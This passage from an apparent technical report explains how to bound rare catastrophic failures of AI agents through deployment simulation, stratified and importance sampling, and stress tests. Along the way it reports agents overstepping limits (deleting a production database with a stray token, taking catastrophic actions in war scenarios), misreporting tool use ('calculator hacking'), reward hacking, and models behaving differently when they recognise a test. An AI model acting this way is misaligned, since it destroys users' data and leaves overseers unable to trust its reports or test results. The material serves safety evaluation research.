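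The fall towards zero depends on assuming that the software has some chance of failing. If the assessor starts with substantial confidence that it contains no faults, a perfect record is no longer surprising, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary results agree much better with the ordinary calculation. As with other priors, such confidence is easier to justify for a verified permission check than for the model.

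Testers can reduce this kind of risk by checking the environment as well as extending the test. Three million more clean runs would not show whether the agent could have deleted anything. Testers can find out by using the agent's own permissions when they run the staged deletions that check the grader, and by repeating those deletions at intervals during the campaign.

### Test tasks and real tasks

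Even independent runs bound the failure rate only for the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a dangerous situation makes up almost none of the test but almost all of deployment. Kaur uses this case to show that, without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

A simple assumption is that no situation is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. Each term w(x) · e(x) in the failure rate can then be at most c times larger in deployment, so the bound becomes:

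p ≈ 3c/n

If databases with misleading names appear in one test task in 100,000 but in one real task in 1,000, they are 100 times as common in real work, so c is at least 100. Three million test runs without a catastrophic action then support a bound no lower than one in 10,000. If the test omits a situation that occurs in real work, c is infinite and the runs give no bound.

Public safety benchmarks differ from everyday use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than ordinary traffic because they contain requests for harmful material, but Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to test this.

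### Replaying real conversations

A company with an existing product can take its test situations from its own records. This also solves much of the cost problem, since three million invented tasks at $100 each would cost $300 million. OpenAI uses a method of this kind, called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

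1. **Sample.** The testers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and remove everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Search.** An automated audit looks through the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
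4. **Forecast.** The testers fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for the new model's deployment.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same graders measure the rates in real traffic, and the testers compare them with the forecasts.

Each run starts from a different message, so the method avoids repeating a few prompts. The GPT-6 Astra system card used the same approach for its 54,218 simulated coding tasks.

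Records can still contain groups of similar cases. Three million past coding tasks might come from only 300 customers, with each customer's tasks sharing the same database names and credentials. For dangers that depend on those names and credentials, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and the safe bound for a new customer is 1%. The three million runs are more informative about the existing customers than about new ones.

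### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who had allowed their data to be used to improve models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories, including sexual content, harassment, invented facts and lying about tool use.

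They first tested whether deployment simulation could predict if a category would become more or less common after a new release. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Among the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with smaller changes, the gap was narrower, with 20 correct predictions for deployment simulation and 16 for Challenging Prompts.

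In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of actual rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

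The method also failed one of its preregistered tests. The team had predicted that the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66). This was partly because many rates had barely changed, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had the smaller error in 8.

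Changes to the simulation and to the comparison figures also weaken the favourable results. The team registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the real rates. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. Before the corrections, simulation was clearly more accurate than Challenging Prompts at forecasting rates (p = 0.006). Afterwards the advantage was borderline (p = 0.047), and the team says this result should not count as confirmation.

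A forecast may be good enough if its errors in either direction are usually small, but an upper bound is dangerous if it is too low. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 12 of 20 categories. A tester who allowed for a 21-fold underestimate would need 63 million clean runs instead of three million. Even that might not be enough, because if the 20 categories were a random sample of all kinds of misbehaviour, up to 14% of the other kinds could have larger errors, at 95% confidence. Database deletion by an agent is also quite unlike any of the 20 categories.

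To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in deployment, so any difference from the real rates must come mainly from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate test responses and the software used in the product, which they have since fixed.

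### Change of usage after release

Past conversations represent future use only if users keep behaving the same way, and a better agent changes what people ask for. Suppose that before a release, one task in 100,000 involves moving a live database, and the agent deletes the database in 10% of these tasks. Its failure rate from such deletions is one in a million. If users learn that the new version is good at this work and the share rises to one in 1,000, the failure rate becomes one in 10,000, even though the agent behaves as it did in the test.

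Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations, although older ones may better cover seasonal work.

They also tested forecasts from clearly outdated data, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. The loss of accuracy is fairly small for chat, where many requests stay the same for years. New abilities are a harder problem. If the old agent could not manage cloud storage, its records contain no requests to clean up a storage account, so replaying them cannot test how the new agent handles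 such a request.

A company can treat the bound as valid only for a stated mix of tasks. After release, it can compare the share of risky tasks, such as those that touch a production database, with their share in the test. The comparison doesn't require any failures, so the company can notice a hundredfold rise in risky work before an agent wrongly deletes data.

### Agents that recognise tests

The problem is more serious if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Clean runs then measure its failure rate only under test conditions, and its rate in deployment could have any value. More runs would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise.

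Tests are usually easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. They separately examined its reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested.

| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
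| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software fixes) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Across all the traditional tests, the detector recognised between 98.9% and 100% of runs. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

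Suppose an agent recognises a share d of test runs and never misbehaves in those. If recognition doesn't depend on how dangerous the task is, only n(1 − d) of the n runs are informative, and the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − d)). When d is 98.9%, only 33,000 of three million runs are informative, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 11,000. When d is 99.99%, only 300 are informative, and the bound is 1%. But recognition probably does depend on the task, since a powerful credential left in plain view looks like a trap. If the agent recognises every dangerous test but not the same danger in real work, the tests give no bound because none of the informative runs contains the danger.

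The detector's figures are a warning, but they don't measure d, because recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and an agent may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its pseudonymous author calls tentative, on Claude models given a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

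Tests can also make agents look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Testers therefore can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes the measured rate too low, or correct for it with a fixed factor.

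A tester also cannot rely on the agent to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses to a set of test prompts showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which responses did. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from WildChat.

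Researchers sometimes try to measure the effect of awareness by strengthening or weakening such a pattern and observing how the model's behaviour changes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern may overlap with the one that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The intervention could therefore change refusals directly, without changing the model's awareness.

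Developers' reports do not establish how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card gives little indication of whether this awareness made those choices safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often.

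Deployment simulation reduces the problem, since its rates in the table are close to those of real traffic. But similar averages do not guarantee similar behaviour in the rare situations that matter. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, apparently in both real and simulated deployments. An agent facing a broken tool may also be more likely to try something drastic, so testers need to compare how often agents suspect a test in real and simulated versions of these situations.

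### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text of the conversation, but an agent's next action also depends on files, databases and online services that may have changed since the original task. Testing on the live systems is too dangerous.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had carried out with GPT-5.4, and had the unreleased GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the simulator, itself a version of GPT-5.4, supplied the result. The simulator had four aids:

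- **The original record.** If the new agent repeats a command, the simulator can return the original result, including any temporary failure.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator can run commands on the files as they were at the time, in a closed container.
- **Past tool calls.** A searchable database shows what each tool's responses normally look like.
- **Read-only connections.** The simulator can look up information from network services without changing anything.

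To test the realism, another model saw the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 redid tasks from its own deployment and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real deployment.

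These results are strong for typical tasks but much weaker evidence about a catastrophic action that occurs once in a million runs, because the comparison would give almost the same score if the simulator handled every such case badly. The original record also helps least when the new agent does something the old one never did. Suppose the coding agent searches the disk for a forgotten administrator's password. If the old agent never looked, the record doesn't show whether a password was there, and the password may not be among the saved code files, so the simulator has to invent an answer. If it always reports that the search found nothing, the agent never gets the access it needs to delete the database, and no run will include the deletion.

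More runs would not correct this error, because the same simulator supplies the results in every run. The tester can check for it by placing working passwords in a sample of tasks and confirming that the agent can find and use them. The company has to determine from its own records how often real systems contain such passwords.

### Failures too rare to replay

Even if the agent, its users and the environment all matched deployment, the sample size would limit how low a failure rate the tests could establish. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of containing it, and bounding the rate at one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure. OpenAI states that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about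 one in 200,000 messages. If the 120,000 coding tasks had contained no failures of a given kind, they would have bounded the rate of that failure at one in 40,000.

Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more data than bounding a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that the search would probably catch any that occurred more often than once in 35,000 conversations. If a perfect grader had found no cases of a known failure in the same number of conversations, the bound would have been one in 233,000. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. The main evidence that it works is that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was relatively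 common.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by drawing more conversations from situations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. They add that even this would miss failures that arise from new abilities if the old conversations never elicit those abilities.

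## Testing dangerous situations more often

Suppose the coding agent has credentials for the production database in one episode in a thousand and cannot delete the database otherwise. A direct test of three million runs would contain about 3,000 that could have ended in a deletion. The company can get the same information by running only 3,000 episodes, all with the credentials present.

Statisticians call this approach stratified sampling. The tester divides deployment into classes of situations, or strata, so that every episode belongs to exactly one. If πₛ is the share of deployment in stratum s and pₛ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is:

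p = Σ πₛ · pₛ

With credentials as stratum 1 and everything else as stratum 0, the example gives p = 0.001 × p₁ + 0.999 × 0. After 2,995 clean runs with credentials, the 95% bound on p₁ is one in 1,000, so the bound on p is one in a million. At $6.86 a run, the test costs $20,500 instead of $20.6 million. Engineers use the same calculation in simulations. *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments* (2011) multiplies the probability of a suspected failure region by a binomial bound on the failure rate inside it. The result is a valid bound only if the region contains all the failures.

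The runs must be a random sample of the real episodes in which the agent holds credentials. A company with a million episodes a day has about 1,000 such episodes daily, so three days of records are enough. A company with 100 episodes a day would need 82 years of records. It could instead add credentials to ordinary tasks such as page-layout fixes, but if real agents mostly hold credentials while moving databases, the test would measure a different rate.

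### When the share is an estimate

If the company doesn't know the share π₁, its runs bound only the failure rate p₁. It can easily estimate the share by counting episodes with credentials in its records, without waiting for a failure. The simplest way to account for sampling error in that estimate is to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the share and 2.5% for the failure rate, then multiply the two upper bounds.

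| Records examined | Episodes with credentials | Clean runs needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 6,800 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 4,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,900 |

With a million records, giving the share only 0.5% of the error and the failure rate 4.5% reduces the test to about 3,400 runs.

The share must also be a share of episodes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. An episode can contain many tool calls. If every episode had 100 calls, and each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of episodes would contain at least one irreversible call.

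Misclassified episodes cause a more serious error. Notebookcheck reports that before the agent deleted the PocketOS database, it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but its permissions allowed any operation. A company that classified episodes only by the credentials it had deliberately given its agents would have put this one in the safe stratum and never tested anything like it.

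### When failure elsewhere is only unlikely

Once agents can find stray tokens, p₀ is no longer zero, and it applies to 99.9% of deployment. Clean runs with credentials do not bound p₀. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated a combined bound for such cases in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, a study of nuclear protection systems, which must respond to many kinds of plant fault.

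If the tester does nₛ runs in each stratum, the chance that all of them are clean is at most e^(−Σ nₛpₛ). A 95% bound has to cover every combination of failure rates that would give a clean test at least 5% of the time, and all of these satisfy:

Σ nₛ · pₛ ≤ ln(20) ≈ 3

The worst combination puts all the failures in the stratum that the tester sampled least relative to its share of deployment. This gives the bound:

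p ≈ 3 × the largest value of πₛ/nₛ

The formula is cautious when the least-tested stratum has fewer than three runs, because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Otherwise it is close to the exact answer. It also avoids adding up a separate 95% bound for each stratum, which would give a higher total. For the coding agent, different ways of dividing the runs give these results:

| Runs with credentials | Runs without | 95% bound on p |
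|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 3,000 | 2,997,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For a fixed number of clean runs, the bound is lowest when each stratum's share of the test equals its share of deployment, as in direct sampling. Using a larger share of the runs to test the agent with credentials does not lower the bound unless something other than the test limits the failure rate in the other strata. The thousandfold reduction in tests in the opening example came entirely from the premise that the agent cannot delete the database without credentials.

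The premise does not have to be absolute. If other evidence shows that episodes without credentials add at most r to the overall failure rate, the number of clean runs needed with credentials is about:

n = 3π₁/(target rate − r)

For a target of one in a million, this is about 6,000 runs if r is half the target and 30,000 if r is nine-tenths of it. The 5% allowance for error must also cover any uncertainty about r.

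Bishop and Povyakalo also show how to prepare for a change in the shares. In their example, 3,000 clean tests over five kinds of demand give a bound of one in 1,000. One kind makes up only 0.2% of demands and is tested six times. If its real share turns out to be 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind limits the bound to 0.22%, and adding 300 tests of every kind keeps the original bound. The same method would work for the coding agent with a moderate number of runs. If the share of episodes with credentials might grow from 0.1% to 1%, about 30,000 clean runs with credentials would still support a bound of one in a million.

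### Making the premise true with permissions

Ordinary software can enforce the premise. A database server rejects a deletion from an account without delete permission, however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. Engineers can list the accounts, check their permissions and test that the server rejects forbidden deletions, all without estimating anything about the model.

But they have to cover every route to the data. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that volumes deleted through its dashboard stay recoverable for 48 hours. Requests through its API, the interface that agents and other programs use, removed volumes immediately. Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the API after an agent used a long-lived token from a developer's machine to delete a production database.

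If the company counts only permanent losses as failures, its test must also cover the people or programs that are supposed to notice a deletion within those 48 hours.

A company can identify exactly which episodes belong to the dangerous stratum by removing all long-lived tokens and having a gateway issue a temporary credential whenever a task needs one. It can then read the share π₁ directly from the gateway's log. An agent might still get past the gateway, so the company should allow for faults in it.

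Suppose the gateway lets a deletion through in at most one in 10,000 of the episodes where an agent without credentials tries to delete something. If a is the share of episodes without credentials in which the agent tries, the failure rate is at most 0.001 × p₁ + 0.0001 × a. The reasoning behind the combined bound now gives:

p ≈ 3 × the larger of 0.001/n₁ and 0.0001/n₀

About 3,000 runs with credentials and 300 without are enough to bound the risk of a deletion at one in a million, provided the agent never attempts one in any of them. If the gateway let through one attempt in 100, the test would need 30,000 runs without credentials.

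The figure of one in 10,000 is the weak point, because permission errors are usually systematic. A command that gets through once will therefore get through every time, and an agent that tries several routes is more likely to find one that works.

### Estimating a rate from an uneven sample

Uneven sampling is more useful when the test is likely to contain failures and the tester wants to estimate the rate. The estimate is Σ πₛkₛ/nₛ, where kₛ is the number of failures in stratum s. For a fixed total number of runs, its variance is lowest when the number of runs in each stratum is proportional to:

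πₛ · √(pₛ(1 − pₛ))

Even a small risk outside the dangerous situation makes testing that situation more often much less efficient. Suppose the agent deletes the database in one in 1,000 episodes with credentials. If it never does so without them, testing only with credentials gives the same precision as direct sampling with a thousandth of the runs. If it also deletes the database in one in 100 million episodes without credentials, those deletions are only 1% of the total, but the best plan uses 76% of its runs to test without credentials. The reduction in runs then falls from 1,000-fold to 58-fold.

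Testers don't know these rates in advance, but they can adjust the plan as results arrive. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares ways of choosing tests for code-writing models, includes a method that allocates runs using upper confidence bounds on each stratum's failure rate. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that such adaptive strategies respond to observed failures, so they don't suit systems where testers expect to see no failures.

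Importance sampling over inputs extends the idea from a few strata to individual situations. The tester draws situations from a proposal q(x) that favours dangerous ones, instead of from their real shares w(x). Each failure then counts by its importance weight, w(x)/q(x):

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ fᵢ · w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because the weight cancels the factor by which the proposal makes a situation more common. The agent stays unchanged, unlike in methods that alter the model and reweight its outputs.

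Suppose half of 10,000 runs have credentials. A failure with credentials gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and a failure without them gets 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Five failures, all with credentials, give an estimated failure rate of 5 × 0.002/10,000, or one in a million. At that rate, direct sampling would take about five million runs to produce five failures.

If each situation either always or never leads to failure, the ideal proposal draws only the failing situations, in proportion to how often they really occur, and every estimate would be exactly right. But building this proposal requires knowing every situation that leads to failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning a good approximation takes many examples of failure.

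### Five-Nines and clustered errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They varied the names, objects and numbers in nine problem templates to create about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem K times and failed if its most common answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

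The failures clustered in particular versions of each problem. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions where the ratio had one cup of water. The model often converted cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not ask for. For gpt-oss, 82% of failures on a juggling problem involved the fraction 2/7. For Gemini, 81% of failures on a fruit-harvest problem occurred when the field had an area of 35, with mistakes in products such as 35 × 43.

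Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such clusters automatically. It starts with every value equally likely and tests a batch of problems. It then makes the values that are common among the failures more likely in the next batch, correcting for how often the current proposal already draws them. After ten rounds, the researchers mixed the learned proposal with the original distribution, which supplied 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws. This mixing, called defensive sampling, prevents extreme weights, so that with 10% of draws from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

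The savings are based on the number of samples needed for equally wide 99% confidence intervals, including the samples used to learn the proposal. The table gives examples with 10% defensive sampling. The smaller and larger K are 4 and 16 for Qwen and Gemini, and 8 and 24 for gpt-oss.

| Model and problem | Failure rate at larger K | Saving at smaller K | Saving at larger K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 1.06 times | 156.22 times |
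| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.31% | 5.36 times | 17.12 times |
| Qwen, fish length | 0.061% | 3.68 times | 16.41 times |
| gpt-oss, objects on trays | 0.11% | 4.36 times | 4.57 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.59% | 1.12 times | 1.00 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. The median saving was 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and problem with results at the larger K. Savings grew with K because majority voting removes occasional errors and leaves the inputs on which a model is consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting. Agents normally act without voting, and a single deletion is enough to destroy the database.

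The confidence intervals use the normal approximation:

p̂ ± 2.58 · s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted results. To check the intervals, the researchers drew 100 separate sample sets from stored model answers and counted how many intervals contained a reference rate, computed from a billion resampled answers. They reported savings only for settings where 98% to 100% of the intervals contained that rate. This check is possible when a model can answer a problem millions of times. For a failure that occurs once in a million agent runs, computing the reference rate would take more runs than the test that the weighted method was meant to replace.

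As in ordinary tests, the normal approximation doesn't work when there are no failures. The cross-entropy method also needs failures, because a batch without any leaves the proposal unchanged. Nine combinations of model and problem produced no failures in the initial 100,000 samples. For these, Kim and colleagues gave the ordinary exact binomial limit, 0.00053% after a million samples. The lowest rate they estimated from actual failures was 0.017%, or about one in 5,900, which is 17 times the five-nines level.

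A proposal that covers one cluster of failures can also make the tester overconfident about the rest. Suppose the true failure rate is two in a million, half from a cluster the proposal covers and half from one it misses. In a test of 100,000 runs with 10% defensive sampling, only the 10,000 defensive runs could reveal the missing cluster, and there is a 99% chance that none will. The tester would then report a narrow interval around one in a million, half the true rate.

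### An upper bound for robots and vehicles

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that replaces the normal approximation with a bound valid for any number of runs. DNV is a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems. Embodied AI is AI that controls physical machines such as drones and autonomous vessels. The method comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), which is about a set of starting conditions from which a machine should operate safely. The set is calculated with a simplified model that may be wrong.

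The method has three stages. A statistical model first learns where failures seem to begin, choosing new tests mostly near the suspected boundary. The tester then samples from a mixture of the suspected region and normal operation. Finally, the tester weights the failures and computes the upper bound:

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/α)/n) + 7 · ln(2/α)/(3λ(n − 1))

Z̄ is the average weighted result, V is its sample variance, α is the permitted chance of error, and λ is the share of runs drawn from normal operation. The bound requires independent runs, a reliable way to recognise failures, and known probabilities for every starting condition under both normal operation and the mixture. DNV adds that the simulator and the assumed operating conditions must be realistic enough.

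Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. The first was a car that had to brake behind another. The calculated safe set assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3 and crashed from 0.845% of the starting conditions. As the number of runs grew, the new bound approached this rate faster than the ordinary binomial bound did. The second was a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights and failed in about 1.37% of cases. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound 1.43%, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being too low.

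At these failure rates a test contains thousands of failures, and importance sampling reduces the random variation in their estimated rate. For a target of one in a million, however, importance sampling needs more runs than direct sampling, because the last term of the formula remains even when there are no failures. At 95% confidence that term is about 8.6/(λn), so importance sampling needs at least 8.6 million runs, compared with three million for direct sampling. At the 99.9% confidence DNV gives as an example, it needs at least 17.7 million runs, compared with 6.9 million.

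A simpler argument gives a better bound after a clean test. Since a share λ of the runs comes from normal operation, no situation can be more than 1/λ times as common in deployment as in the test. The earlier formula for mismatched tasks, 3c/n, therefore gives a bound of 3/(λn). This is still higher than 3/n because the method does not assume that the suspected region contains every failure. That assumption would be risky, since the region learned for the drone missed some failures.

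Both research teams also knew the exact probability of every input because they had chosen the distributions themselves. Nobody can calculate the probability that a coding agent will receive a particular request with a particular set of files, database and credentials. The company can compute weights only for features it can count in its records, such as whether the agent has credentials or which kind of database it is using. Within each combination of features, it still has to draw real tasks at random.

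## What stress tests can and cannot bound

In a stress test, testers choose or build situations that are likely to provoke a failure, instead of drawing real tasks at random. For the coding agent, this might be a task with an expired password, an administrator's credential in a nearby file and a user who wants the job done in ten minutes. Stress tests are an efficient way to find failures because testers don't need to know how often such situations occur in real work. Without that frequency, however, the results are hard to convert into a failure rate for deployment.

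### How testers search for failures

The simplest method is to write scenarios by hand. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on 12 models a task in a simulated war or laboratory. Only one available action was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. A second model described the outcome of each action, which was set to be bad 75% of the time. Most of the agents took the catastrophic action within 30 rounds, in 13% to 99% of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios.

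Automated auditors can produce many more scenarios. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a seed instruction describing the kind of test to run, then invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. The judge reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour, by default from 1 to 10. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. According to Anthropic, a later add-on called Dish runs the tests with the product's real system prompt and surrounding software.

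The auditor can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. This improves the search but makes the results harder to count, because one transcript may contain several attempts at the same step. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an experiment that limited each audit to 30 auditor turns and disabled this feature to simplify measurement.

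Other searches use a score based on earlier results to choose the next situation. An early example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. One agent controlled a simulated human body and fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. Failures this rare give a search almost no information to guide it, so the researchers trained a failure predictor on data from earlier stages of the agent's training, when it fell more often. The search drew a batch of ordinary starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, the search found a crash in 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

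The predictor helps only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues treated finding a failure and estimating the failure rate as separate problems. They showed that the fastest search runs the agent repeatedly in the single situation where failure is most likely. Finding that situation means maximizing e(x), whereas the failure rate is the average of e(x) over deployment. They estimated the rate by importance sampling over starting positions.

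### What each result proves

A failure in situation x proves that the elicitation probability e(x) is above zero. If x can occur in deployment, the failure rate is also above zero, and:

p ≥ w(x) · e(x)

The tester has to rerun a situation that produced a failure with fresh samples to estimate its elicitation probability, e(x), because the first failure may have been a fluke. A search that runs 10,000 situations once each has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure even if e(x) is only 1 in 10,000 for every situation.

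Suppose the coding agent deletes the database in 20% of the fresh runs. If the situation makes up one in 1,000 deployment episodes, it adds one in 5,000 to the overall failure rate. If it makes up one in ten million, it adds one in 50 million, which is negligible against a target of one in a million. The tester needs to know both the failure rate in the situation and the situation's share of deployment, as in stratified sampling. Nobody knows that share for the scenarios that Xu and colleagues built, so their results show that the agents can take catastrophic actions but not how often they would do so in deployment.

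A clean stress test needs a further premise. After n independent stressed runs without a failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate under stress, p′, at 3/n. The same bound applies to ordinary use if p is no higher than p′. This must be true if stress makes failure at least as likely as every ordinary situation does, because p is an average over ordinary situations. If p′ is at least a times p, the bound becomes:

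p ≤ 3/(an)

If stress multiplies the failure rate by a factor a of 1,000, then 3,000 clean stress runs are enough to bound the unstressed rate at one in a million. But clean runs can't be used to estimate a. If stress instead makes the agent a hundred times less likely to fail, even three million clean runs bound the unstressed rate only at one in 10,000.

### When the trigger is dull

Stress could make the coding agent safer if the dangerous situation is an ordinary one. Suppose a user asks it to remove databases that nobody has read for 90 days. An update has reset the access log, so the production database appears unused, and the agent deletes it. The user isn't in a hurry and no password has expired. This situation occurs in one in 100,000 deployment episodes, and the agent always fails in it.

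Suppose also that the agent checks every destructive command twice when it sees a powerful credential or an impatient user. The company could then run three million stress tests without a deletion and claim a failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate is ten times that. More stress tests of the same kind would not help, but directly sampling 300,000 ordinary episodes would give a 95% chance of finding the failure.

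A search guided by a score may also miss this trigger. The agent behaves normally in similar cleanup tasks, so the judge gives those transcripts low scores and the search moves elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that making a scenario more realistic can make it less effective as a stress test. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They ran about 20 audits per setup for each of four auditor-target pairs. Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs already scored near the minimum.

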